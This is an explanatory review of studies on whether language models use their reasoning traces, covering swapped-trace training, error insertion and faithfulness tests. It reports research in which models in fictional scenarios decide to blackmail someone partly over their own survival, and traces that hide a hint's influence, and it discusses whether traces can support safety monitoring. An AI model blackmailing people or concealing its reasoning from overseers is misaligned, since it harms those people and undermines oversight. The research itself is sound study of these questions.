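In the formality test, the user asked for a story with a randomly chosen formality score, then gave feedback for up to five turns. The user said whether the story was too formal or too informal and gave the requested and actual scores. A score counted as controllable if it was reachable to within 0.1 from at least 90% of opening messages.

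Without examples in the prompt, none of the three models tested was controllable over the whole scale. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The models often overshot, making a story that had been too formal too informal, even though the feedback contained both scores.

A model could cover the whole scale by writing stories of every formality while ignoring the user's requests, so Cheng and colleagues measured the gap between the requested and actual scores. This gap would average 0.33 if the scores were random. With five examples, Qwen3-4B had a median gap of 0.09. Without examples, even the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen had a gap of about 0.25.

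Cheng and colleagues conclude that models are "seldom controllable on simple tasks", but their results vary widely by task. Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly accurate when asked for an even or odd number, or for a string of 1 to 10 characters. The language models in the main tests had 14 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models were more controllable, so the figures may not hold for the strongest current models.

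### Why the two pictures differ

Much of the contrast with the 2023 results comes from how the two studies chose their inputs. Bhargava and colleagues searched for the best string for each target and needed only one to work. Cheng and colleagues sampled ordinary requests, so they were very unlikely to find a rare string that would have worked. They had checked by hand that some input could produce stories at both ends of the formality scale, so the models' failures show only that ordinary requests didn't reliably produce such stories.

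The studies also count success differently, so a model could do very well by the 2023 measure and still appear barely controllable by the newer one. The 97% is an average over pairs, each with its own passage and target, so a failure on one passage has no effect on the others. In GenCtrl, a single value has to be reachable from nearly every opening. The definition sets the threshold at 90%, but the algorithm is stricter and keeps only the values reached from every opening in the sample. With a 90% threshold and two error allowances of 5% each, the formula for the sample size requires 57 openings. A value reachable from 97% of all openings would be reached from all 57 with a probability of 0.97⁵⁷, or about 18%.

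The targets also differ. A model is already likely to produce the true next word in an article, whereas the formality test covers the whole scale, including scores that a model seldom produces unprompted. In that respect it resembles the test with random targets, where the 2023 success rate was only 46%. Formality is also a property of a whole story, and a string that fixes the next token may have little effect a hundred tokens later, when the output also depends on everything the model has written since.

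The 2023 search gives an idea of the most that intermediate text could do to steer a model's output. GenCtrl is closer to normal use, because the process that produces its requests doesn't test whether each one gets the desired result before sending it. A model writing a trace is in a similar position, except that its training may have taught it which texts tend to help.

### Control inside the model

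*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026), a survey of control theory in AI, describes a generative model as four nested controlled systems. In the innermost, information moves between tokens within a layer. In the second it moves from layer to layer, in the third from one generated token to the next, and in the outermost between the model and the outside world. Each step of an outer system requires a complete run of the systems inside it. A model that writes a trace is running the third system, while a user who sends a prompt acts on the fourth.

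They consider the outermost process the hardest to control, because the user sees only the model's replies and can't read or change its internal state. Their evidence is Gemma3-4B's results on the formality test without examples, where the controllable values covered barely half of the scale after five turns. These results come from the GenCtrl experiment, and Amo Alonso worked on both papers, so they aren't independent confirmation.

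In their account, ordinary generation also has a weakness. The model chooses each token locally, without correcting for how the whole text will turn out, so early errors can compound. A trace that starts with a multiplication error may lead to a wrong answer even if every later step is sound.

Someone with access to the hidden states can steer a model without adding any text. In one method that the survey describes, researchers fit a linear formula that reads a property, such as negative sentiment, from a hidden state h:

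reading = W · h + b

The controller does nothing while the reading stays within an allowed range. If the reading leaves the range, the controller adds the smallest vector that brings it back. For example, if W = (3, 4), b = 0 and h = (2, 1), the reading is 10. If the upper limit is 5, the smallest correction is (−0.6, −0.8), which changes the hidden state to (1.4, 0.2) and the reading to 5.

On Llama-3-8B, this method reduced negative sentiment while keeping the text about as natural as before. Like the short strings in "What's the Magic Word?", the correction changes the output without supplying an argument for the change. Someone must also specify the desired range in advance, which is easy for sentiment but would amount to knowing the answer for a math problem.

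## Training on wrong or mismatched traces

An automated search can find gibberish that steers a model towards a known answer, but a model solving a new problem has to write its own text. To test whether that text must be valid, researchers have trained models on invalid traces followed by correct answers. This approach developed from earlier experiments that changed only the prompt.

### Invalid examples in a prompt

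In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote the worked examples in a prompt so that the steps no longer led to the answer. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one finds that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach 39.

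InstructGPT, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, solved 15.4% of the GSM8K word problems when the examples in its prompt gave only answers, 48.5% when they included valid steps and 39.5% when the steps were invalid. Invalid steps therefore produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from valid ones. But accuracy was only 11.0% when the steps used the wording and numbers of unrelated problems, so the relevance of the steps mattered much more than their validity.

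When the model answered correctly, its own steps were almost always valid, unlike those in the examples. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model had already learned to solve such problems in pretraining and mainly learned from the examples what format to use. Their result therefore doesn't show that a model can answer correctly after writing invalid steps itself.

In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues repeated the test on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks chosen because language models did badly on them. They could afford to test only Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. On average, invalid examples worked nearly as well as valid ones and better than answers alone. They also found mistakes in the published examples for three of the tasks. One example changed −41 to −61 halfway through, multiplied by −3 and still arrived at 123, the product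 of −41 and −3.

### Mazes and search traces

Training is a stronger test than prompting because the model learns to write the invalid traces itself. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained models from scratch to find paths through mazes, where a program can check every step of a trace.

Each maze is a grid of 30 by 30 cells, some free and some walls, with a start and a goal. The model receives the layout and has to write out a path. The answer is correct if every move leads to an adjacent free cell and the last one reaches the goal. The path doesn't have to be the shortest.

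The traces record the steps of A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard search algorithm. For each cell n that it reaches, A* calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of moves from the start, and h(n) is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. The algorithm keeps an open list of cells to explore and a closed list of explored cells. At each step it moves the open cell with the lowest f to the closed list and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list. It stops when it moves the goal to the closed list.

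Suppose the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5). The cell (1, 4) is one move from the start and 1 + 1 = 2 from the goal, so f = 3. The cell (1, 2) is also one move from the start but 1 + 3 = 4 from the goal, so f = 5. A* therefore explores (1, 4) before (1, 2). The trace records "create 1 4 c1 c2" when the algorithm adds (1, 4) to the open list, and "close 1 4 c1 c2" when it explores that cell.

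The checker replays each operation in a model's trace on its own open and closed lists. It rejects the trace if an operation is malformed, enters a wall, adds a cell that isn't next to the one just closed, or closes a cell that isn't on the open list. It also rejects a trace that never reaches the goal or leads to a different path from the one in the answer.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained three models on the same 500,000 mazes. They trained the first on only the correct paths, the second on the correct paths and correct A* traces, and the third on the correct paths but with each maze's A* trace taken from a different maze. Each model had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, and began with random parameters, so it had no prior knowledge of language or mazes.

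The models trained on mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm, which have no loops, and on mazes with walls placed at random on 30–50% of the cells. The tests included types the models hadn't seen, such as depth-first mazes, which have many long corridors, and "drunkard's walk" mazes, which look like caves with open chambers.

### Accuracy with swapped traces

The table shows how often each model found a path. The figures in brackets are the percentages of correct answers that came with a valid trace.

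| Training mazes | Test mazes | Answers only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Wilson | 10.0% | 79.9% (97.7%) | 83.3% (0%) |
| Wilson | Depth-first | 0.0% | 54.0% (92.0%) | 52.6% (0%) |
| Wilson | Drunkard's walk | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% (0%) |
| Random walls | Random walls | Not reported | 56.2% (81.1%) | 89.1% (0%) |
| Random walls | Drunkard's walk | Not reported | 62.1% (85.2%) | 95.4% (0%) |

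On Wilson mazes, training on swapped traces worked about as well as training on correct ones and far better than training without traces. The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. Most closed a cell that wasn't on the open list, typically because they started from the wrong place, and many others ran into walls.

The most surprising result came from training on random-wall mazes. On the unfamiliar drunkard's-walk mazes, the model trained on swapped traces scored 33 percentage points higher than the one trained on correct traces. When the researchers repeated the training with different initial parameters, the gap fell to 21.5 points, which is still large. But they don't report an answer-only model for random-wall mazes, so it is unclear how much of the 95.4% depends on having a trace at all.

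Training with rewards for correct answers later raised the accuracy of both kinds of model, and the swapped traces remained invalid.

### Correct answers after invalid traces

Even models trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace and then a correct path. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a trace's validity does not reliably predict whether the answer is correct.

Their own figures suggest a closer connection than this implies. The five test sets were the same size, so one can combine the results. For the model trained on Wilson mazes with correct traces, about 98% of valid traces led to a correct answer, compared with about 3% of invalid ones. For the model trained on random-wall mazes, the figures are about 97% and 10%. The percentages for valid traces are high partly because the checker rejects any trace that disagrees with the answer. The Wilson model also failed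 almost completely on two of the five types of maze, which strengthens the connection in the combined results. Still, when either model produced an invalid trace, its answer was usually wrong.

The connection between valid traces and correct answers weakened on harder mazes. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. The model solved 67.8% of new mazes in this range, and 87.9% of its correct answers had valid traces. On mazes that required 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, accuracy fell to 16.2%, and only 51.8% of the correct answers had valid traces.

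### Mixing correct and swapped traces

Using 50,000 Wilson mazes, Valmeekam and colleagues found that accuracy followed a U-shaped curve as the share of swapped traces rose. Accuracy was 64.7% with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three-quarters. It was higher when all the traces were correct, and about as high or higher when all were swapped. If correct traces taught the model a useful method and swapped traces merely failed to, accuracy should have declined steadily.

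The researchers suggest that the consistency of traces matters more than their correctness. Possibly, a model trained on correct traces can learn to copy the path from the trace, while one trained on swapped traces can learn to ignore the trace and find the path from the maze. A model trained on a mixture would have to learn both methods and when to use each, with fewer examples of either. Consistent with this, 81% of correct answers had valid traces when half of the training traces were swapped, but only 30% did when three-quarters were.

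Consistency explains the dip in the middle of the curve, but not why swapped traces work better than none. Training data without traces are also perfectly consistent, but the model trained on them scored only 10.0%.

### Why an unrelated trace might help

A swapped trace adds thousands of positions between the maze and the answer. Each position can attend to the whole maze, so the network could use them for parallel work, as the network of Pfau and colleagues did with dots. The trace can't record results for the current maze, because the training data pair mazes with unrelated traces, so it is in effect filler.

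Pfau and colleagues' network couldn't learn to use filler from final answers alone, but the maze model may have had an easier task because its answers are whole paths. Each cell in a path is a training target, whereas a 3SUM answer provides only one. The maze model also reads back each cell as it writes the path, so it can do part of the serial work while writing the answer.

Alternatively, the benefit may come from training on the traces rather than from writing them at test time. Even a swapped trace contains many examples of which cells are adjacent and how far they are from a goal. Learning to predict such traces may teach a network about grids in general, which could help it find paths. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found something similar with Coconut, which kept its advantage on logic problems after they removed its vectors.

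Training a model on dots of the same length, or removing the swapped traces at test time, could separate these explanations, but the maze study did neither.

Swapped traces sometimes beat correct ones, perhaps because a model trained on correct traces may depend too much on a search procedure it carries out imperfectly. Across all the test mazes, 31% of the traces from the random-wall model trained on correct traces were malformed, compared with 4% for the model trained on swapped traces. If a model that relies on its trace makes a mistake in the search, the path it copies from the trace is likely to be wrong too. An error in a swapped trace does little harm if the model has learned not to rely on the trace.

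Overfitting to the search procedure would explain the large gap on unfamiliar mazes, but not the 33-point lead that swapped traces also had on random-wall mazes, which the models had seen in training. The difficulty of running a long search without mistakes probably matters too.

### Swapped traces in arithmetic

If swapped traces work only as filler, they should stop helping when a problem has too many steps that depend on one another. In an experiment that bears on this, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, 2026) trained models with 124 million parameters on iGSM, a collection of computer-generated word problems. The problems use arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after division by 23, so 21 + 18 = 16. The generator records which quantities each step needs, so a program can check the traces.

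The training problems required up to 15 operations. The table shows accuracy for the model trained on correct traces and the model trained on swapped ones.

| Test problems | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 operations, all lengths together | 100.0% | 81.7% |
| Exactly 15 operations | 98.8% | 19.9% |
| 20 operations | 83.3% | 16.5% |
| 23 operations | 58.0% | 17.4% |

Short problems account for most of the 81.7%. With swapped traces, the model solved almost every problem of up to four operations, 82–96% of those with five to seven, and 30% of those with eleven. On the longest problems, it did little better than always answering 0, which would be right about 15% of the time. Using swapped traces with the right number of steps made no difference.

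One would expect this pattern if the network can do a short calculation within its layers but has to write down intermediate results for a long one. The maze and arithmetic results may differ because an iGSM answer is a single number, so the model can't do any of the serial work while writing it. Success on the short problems doesn't show that the swapped traces helped, since a network might solve them just as well with no trace.

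Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on traces with some of the tokens shuffled. With 10% shuffling, the model wrote no valid traces but was as accurate as the model trained on correct ones. On problems with 23 operations, accuracy was 60.1% with 10% shuffling and 27.8% with 30%. A lightly shuffled trace fails a strict check but still contains most of the intermediate results, which a swapped trace doesn't, so the two have very different effects on long problems.

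### Swapped traces in a pretrained model

Most language models are pretrained before they are trained on traces, which could change the effect of a mismatch. Valmeekam and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the A* traces written as English sentences.

| Test mazes | Answers only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
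| Wilson | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Depth-first | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Drunkard's walk | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |
| Random walls | 0.2% | 6.0% | 0.7% |

Finetuning on swapped traces greatly improved on the original model, which solved only 1.3% of Wilson mazes, and the researchers say these preliminary results suggest their findings can extend to pretrained models. But finetuning on answers alone also brought a large improvement. Swapped traces gave almost no benefit over answers alone on any type of maze and did considerably worse on drunkard's-walk mazes. Correct traces were better than swapped ones on every type, most clearly on depth-first and drunkard's-walk mazes. The advantage of swapped traces in the small models therefore didn't carry over to the larger one.

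### Wrong contents in an intact structure

Distillation trains one model on another model's output. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) used distillation to test which features of a long trace matter. They finetuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct solutions by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, then repeated the training with altered traces. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of math problems.

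| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No finetuning | 56.7% |
| Unaltered traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that reach wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps in random order | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

Training on traces with wrong answers or corrupted digits lowered scores by only a few points, while changing the order or origin of the steps removed the whole gain from training. Li and colleagues conclude that a trace's logical structure matters more than the content of its individual steps. The small differences are uncertain, though. Most of the gap between unaltered traces and traces with wrong answers comes from AIME 2024, where the scores were 40% and 30%, a difference of three out of 30 competition problems.

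The sharp drop when all the digits are random suggests another reading, that a model can still learn the correct digits when only some are random. Suppose each digit has a 70% chance of being replaced by a random digit from 0 to 9. The original digit then appears 37% of the time (30% when it is left alone and 7% when the random digit matches it), while each other digit appears 7% of the time. The correct digit is still by far the most likely, so a model that learns these probabilities can write mostly correct numbers. When all the digits are random, every digit is equally likely, so the data don't show which is correct.

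If this is right, the model may tolerate errors in its training data without writing similar errors in its own traces. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues gave a model invalid examples, its own steps were valid. Neither experiment shows that a model can calculate correctly while writing wrong numbers.

In their closest test to a swapped trace, Li and colleagues finetuned a model on traces in which every step was replaced with one from another problem. This lowered the score of a model that could already use its own text by 12 points, even though the final worked solution after each trace was unaltered. The model began to refer to earlier steps that didn't exist, such as a "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

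### Question answering and readable traces

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, fine-tuned models on traces with two checkable steps. The first classifies the question, and the second picks out the passage or fact that answers it. For example, when the question is who else employed Morus Hasratyan while he worked for Haigazian University in 1965–1966, a correct trace classifies the relation as "during" and quotes the fact that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. An incorrect trace gives the wrong relation and an irrelevant fact, but is still followed by the correct answer.

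The researchers used three tests. CoTemp asks about events that overlap in time, MARCO contains real search queries, and bAbI has short reading exercises.

| Test and model | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
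| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Correct traces beat incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons and lost in the other three, which supports the researchers' claim that correct traces don't always improve the answers. But only Qwen3-1.7B on MARCO did much better with traces of either kind than with answers alone. The other comparisons are weak evidence about what makes intermediate text useful, because the text hardly helped in them.

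The incorrect traces were also less wrong than their name suggests. By the study's own measure, models trained on them still picked the right fact for 57% and 74% of CoTemp questions. On MARCO, they picked the right fact more often than models trained on correct traces. bAbI was the only dataset on which they never picked the right facts.

In a second experiment, Bhambri and colleagues compared the traces that help a model with those that people find readable. They divided 100 people into four groups, and each group read either traces by DeepSeek's R1, summaries of those traces, explanations of them, or the short rule-based traces. On a scale from 1 to 5, R1's traces scored 3.31 for helping readers understand the model's conclusion, compared with 4.86 for the rule-based traces. R1's traces also took much more mental effort to read (4.65 against 2.31).

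Training on R1's traces nevertheless gave the highest accuracy in all but one of the models tested, while the rule-based traces gave the lowest. More readable traces are therefore not always more useful for training. But R1's traces were also much longer and contained more work on each question, so the experiment doesn't show that unreadable text is better for a model.

### Strict checks and small models

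The checkers in the maze and arithmetic studies reject a whole trace for a single mistake, so an invalid trace can be almost entirely correct. If a trace has 1,000 operations and each independently has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the trace has only a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of being valid.

Some mistakes are also harmless. In one iGSM problem, a step should add the quantity Q to another number. The checker rejects a trace that adds A instead, although the sum is the same because A and Q both equal 21. Puduppully and colleagues trained their model only on valid traces, but on the hardest problems, 31.6% of its correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of these traces had no errors of form or arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. Such a trace can still supply most of the results that the answer needs.

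Larger models can recover from more serious errors. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that they sometimes reached the right answer after a corrupted trace even when the question had been removed. The trace was then their only context, so it must have contained enough information to find the answer.

The strictness of the checkers weakens the claim that correct answers often follow bad traces, but it doesn't affect the result with swapped traces, because those traces describe a different problem from the start. A more serious objection to that result is that it comes from small models trained on one task. The maze models were trained only on mazes, with 500,000 examples in which the trace was irrelevant. A large language model has learned from human writing, in which the result of one step usually matters to the next.

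Success with swapped traces shows that a transformer can learn to write a trace that looks like a search and get the answer right without using the results written in the trace. We therefore can't infer from the form of a trace alone that the model followed the procedure it describes. But the experiment can't show that a particular large model ignores its own traces.

### Should people read traces as thinking?

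Kambhampati and colleagues argue more broadly from this work that calling traces "thinking" is wishful and poorly supported, gives users false confidence, and leads researchers in unproductive directions. Much of their evidence comes from their own group, which took part in the maze, question-answering and iGSM studies, but Li and colleagues worked independently.

They claim that traces don't need a meaning that people can interpret, though traces may sometimes have one. They argue that any meaning people find may be there only because the training data contained similar text. They exempt tool calls, which must be valid instructions for other programs. They also don't object to research on how the tokens help the model.

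One of their arguments concerns the "aha" that sometimes appears in R1's traces. A person may say "aha" because of a sudden change of mind, but the model's next forward pass differs from the previous one only by that extra token. This is a good reason not to treat the word as evidence of an insight. The preceding text could still have made a new result available, which the model then used.

Kambhampati and colleagues recommend that users check the answer, if possible with a separate program, instead of judging it by the trace. They also advise against relying on traces to monitor models in safety-critical settings until there is better evidence that traces correspond to the model's internal computation.

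In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati suggests that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning. On this account, a trace makes it easier for the model to produce a suitable answer, much as muttering can help a person remember something. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees, saying that the company's model "is reasoning like a human would". He points to the chain of thought behind its solution of a famous geometry problem, the unit distance problem. OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of that text, so outsiders can't use it to check his claim. The researchers interviewed for the article agreed that negative findings about small models may not apply to the newest ones.

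Kambhampati and colleagues say that no theory connects the meaning of a trace to the solution, beyond the fact that the trace changes the probabilities of later tokens. But Merrill and Sabharwal provide part of such a theory by explaining why long serial problems call for written intermediate results. Swapped traces can't carry those results, and they failed on long iGSM problems in a study that Kambhampati co-wrote. This is the strongest case against the position, and it doesn't depend on any likeness to human thought.

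Written results needn't be readable to people, but a pretrained model has already learned ordinary notation and would need further training to switch to a private code. InstructGPT wrote valid steps even after a prompt full of invalid ones. It is therefore reasonable to expect pretrained models' traces on hard problems to contain real intermediate results, though they may also contain errors and irrelevant text. A person monitoring a model may learn something important from such a trace even if it is not a complete or reliable account and would fail a step-by-step check.

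This reply depends on the model keeping the habits it learned from human text. Kambhampati and colleagues expect those habits to weaken as developers do more training that rewards only correct answers.

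## When the content of the steps matters

A small model trained on swapped traces can answer correctly while ignoring the trace it has just written. To find out whether a larger model uses its trace, one can change the trace and see whether the answer changes. The results are easiest to interpret on a task like the cup problem, where one can calculate exactly how each change should affect the answer.

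### One wrong line in a list of swaps

Four cups marked A to D stand in positions 1 to 4, and someone swaps them in pairs. The table shows a correct trace and one with an error at the second swap. Every later step in the second trace is correct.

| Positions swapped | Correct trace | Trace with a slip |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D | A B C D |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D | B A C D |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D | C B A D |
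| 3 and 4 | B C D A | C B D A |
| 1 and 3 | D C B A | D B C A |

Making the later swaps correctly can't fix the slip, because applying the same swap to two different orders always gives two different orders. In an example from *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a model sorting numbers makes the same kind of mistake unprompted. It should write 1 4 3 2 5 but writes 1 4 2 3 5, then applies the next swap to the wrong list.

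In arithmetic, a wrong step sometimes doesn't change the final answer. In one iGSM trace from Puduppully and colleagues, a step uses the wrong quantity, but a later step multiplies the result by zero, so the answer is still right. The answer to the cup problem would also be right if the question were only about cup A, which ends in position 4 either way.

A model can recover because the starting order and the swaps are still in the prompt. After the wrong line C B A D, it could correct the error silently by writing B C D A, as if the line above had been correct. To do this, it would have to work out the first three swaps within its layers. It could also correct the error openly, by writing that the second line should have been B C A D.

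Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested 25 open-weight models on lists of 2 to 24 cup swaps. Xin replaced the latest cup order in a partial solution with a wrong one and had each model continue from there. Qwen3-14B carried the wrong order through to its answer in 97% of cases before post-training (the training that follows pretraining) and almost 100% after it. No model returned to the correct order in more than 6% of cases. The smallest Qwen3 model followed the wrong order only 16–18% of the time, mostly because it lost track of the cups. The prompt's fixed format probably discouraged models from openly correcting errors, so a model that is free to comment on its work might catch more of them.

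Silent corrections are easier in word problems, where the right number often appears elsewhere in the text. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) altered a number in correct traces by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, then let each model continue. All three recovered more often from an increase of 101 than from an increase of 1. With the larger error, GPT-4 made more open corrections and fewer silent ones, while the other two mainly made more silent ones. GPT-4 recovered most often when the correct number had appeared earlier, and least often when the wrong number appeared twice.

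These experimenters inserted the errors themselves. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues looked for cases where models silently corrected their own errors. They found such cases only on questions the model had probably seen during training.

### Four ways to change a trace

For most tasks, nobody can calculate what the model should write after an altered step, so the results are harder to interpret. Researchers mainly use four kinds of change:

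| Change | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short and ask for the answer | The model still needed some of the missing text | The model could already give this answer at that point |
| Insert an error and let the model continue | The model used the altered text | The model ignored the error, corrected it or found the answer another way |
| Reword the trace | The exact wording mattered, or the new version lost some content | The answer didn't depend on a code hidden in the wording |
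| Return to one sentence and let the model write a different one | The choice of sentence affected the outcome | The model took another route to the answer, or expressed the same idea later |

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut, inserted errors into and reworded the reasoning traces of a model with 175 billion parameters. The traces were short, averaging four sentences. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The correct answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. When the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model clearly used the altered step. It calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%.

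The model depended on its trace much more for some tasks than for others. The middle columns of this table show roughly what share of answers changed when the experimenters cut the trace or inserted an error, averaged over the places where they did so.

| Task | Changed by cutting | Changed by an error | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
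| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 7% | 15% | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

The model could answer nearly all the ARC Easy questions without a trace, so the trace could add little. On AQuA, where the trace helped most, removing the whole trace changed more than 60% of the answers. LogiQA is an exception, because the trace changed many answers there but hardly improved accuracy, which shows that a trace can affect a model's answers without being useful.

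In the rewording test, another model paraphrased the beginning of each trace without seeing the question, and the original model continued from the paraphrase. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost every task, which is evidence against hidden information in the wording.

### When the last line decides the answer

Error tests can be misleading if the trace ends by stating the answer. Suppose a model reads "4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 9 = 15. The answer is 16." and replies 16. It has copied the last line, so we learn little about whether it needed the calculations.

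Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, measured this effect with worked solutions to GSM8K problems. Errors in the last third of a solution lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B by 76 percentage points when the solution ended by stating the answer. Without that statement, they lowered it by only 4 points. When the steps were correct but the final statement was wrong, accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero in models of about 7 billion parameters. Qwen 2.5-32B, however, followed the wrong statement only about 1% of the time.

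Garcia recommends first checking how well the model answers from the question alone. If the trace doesn't improve accuracy, a model that still answers correctly when the trace contains errors may be answering from the question. The cup experiment avoids both problems because the error comes before the final answer and the models can't solve long lists without writing out steps.

### Which sentences change the outcome

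Cutting a trace short can also make an important sentence look useless. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 14-billion-parameter model, trained on R1's traces, that was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits each to get 20. But 6 is 110 in binary, and the leading zero of the first digit doesn't count, so the answer is 19. The thirteenth sentence of the trace is a plan to convert the number to decimal. The model then gets 419,430, calculates that this needs 19 bits, and identifies why this differs from 20.

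If the experimenters make the model answer right after sentence 13, it gets the problem wrong because it hasn't done the conversion yet. If they let it keep reasoning, it is much more likely to reach 19 than it was before that sentence.

To measure this, Bogdan and colleagues returned to the point just before each sentence and let the model continue 100 times. They kept the continuations in which the next sentence had a different meaning, and compared their final answers with those from 100 continuations that included the original sentence:

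importance = Σ p(a) × log(p(a) / q(a))

The sum is over all final answers a, where q(a) is the share of continuations that end in a with the original sentence and p(a) is the share with a different one. Suppose 80% of runs give 19 with the original sentence, 30% give 19 with a different one, and the rest give 20. The importance is 0.3 × log(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.2) = 0.58, using natural logarithms. If changing the sentence doesn't change the shares, the importance is zero.

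By this measure, the most important sentences were those that set out a plan or reconsidered earlier work. Calculations mattered most only when the experimenters forced an immediate answer. The model may still need the calculations, though. If it loses the line "4 × 6 = 24", it will probably write it again in other words, because its plan leads there. Resampling shows where a trace could have taken another direction. To see what happens when a written result is wrong, experimenters can insert an error.

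The main experiment covered one model and only 20 traces, from ten math problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time. Such tests also require hundreds of runs for each prompt. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* reports that a simple classifier can predict a sentence's importance from the model's hidden states.

### Edits the model would not have written

Many experimenters write the replacement sentences themselves. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this affects the results, using fictional scenarios in which a model may decide to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. The inserted sentences expressed doubt, for example, or raised ethical objections. Sentences written by hand, or taken from another model or another trace, had little effect on the decision. Sentences similar in meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much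 larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail. A model may ignore or quickly override a sentence that doesn't fit, so a weak response to an unnatural edit is poor evidence that the model ignores its own text.

Deleting a sentence isn't enough either, because the model may repeat the idea later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until the idea stayed out of the trace. Statements about the model's own survival were easy to remove, and removing them hardly affected the decision to blackmail. Plans were harder to remove and affected the decision more.

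Tests of single sentences can also miss an influence that builds up slowly. The researchers took traces that a model wrote after seeing a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" but that never mentioned the hint. They added increasingly long portions of these traces to prompts without the hint. The model chose the hinted answer more often as the portions grew longer, usually without a jump at any one sentence.

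### Steps that make almost no difference

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a step decorative if it has almost no effect on the answer. They measure the effect by slightly changing the numbers in a step, then asking the model for its answer right after that step. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The step's score is the average of the two effects on the probability of the model's original answer.

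Suppose altering a step lowers this probability from 95% to 93% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 60% to 20% when they are not. The effects are 0.02 and 0.40, so the score is 0.21. The first effect shows whether the answer needs this step, and the second shows whether the step can support the answer by itself, as a correct check might after a faulty calculation.

On MATH, a collection of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. In one example, the model wrote a correct check and then did not use it in its answer.

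The score probably misses some necessary steps because the experimenters ask for the answer immediately. A decision like the one in sentence 13 could score close to zero even though the solution depends on it. But when Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces, accuracy stayed nearly the same, whereas removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. Many of the low-scoring steps were therefore redundant for problems of this difficulty.

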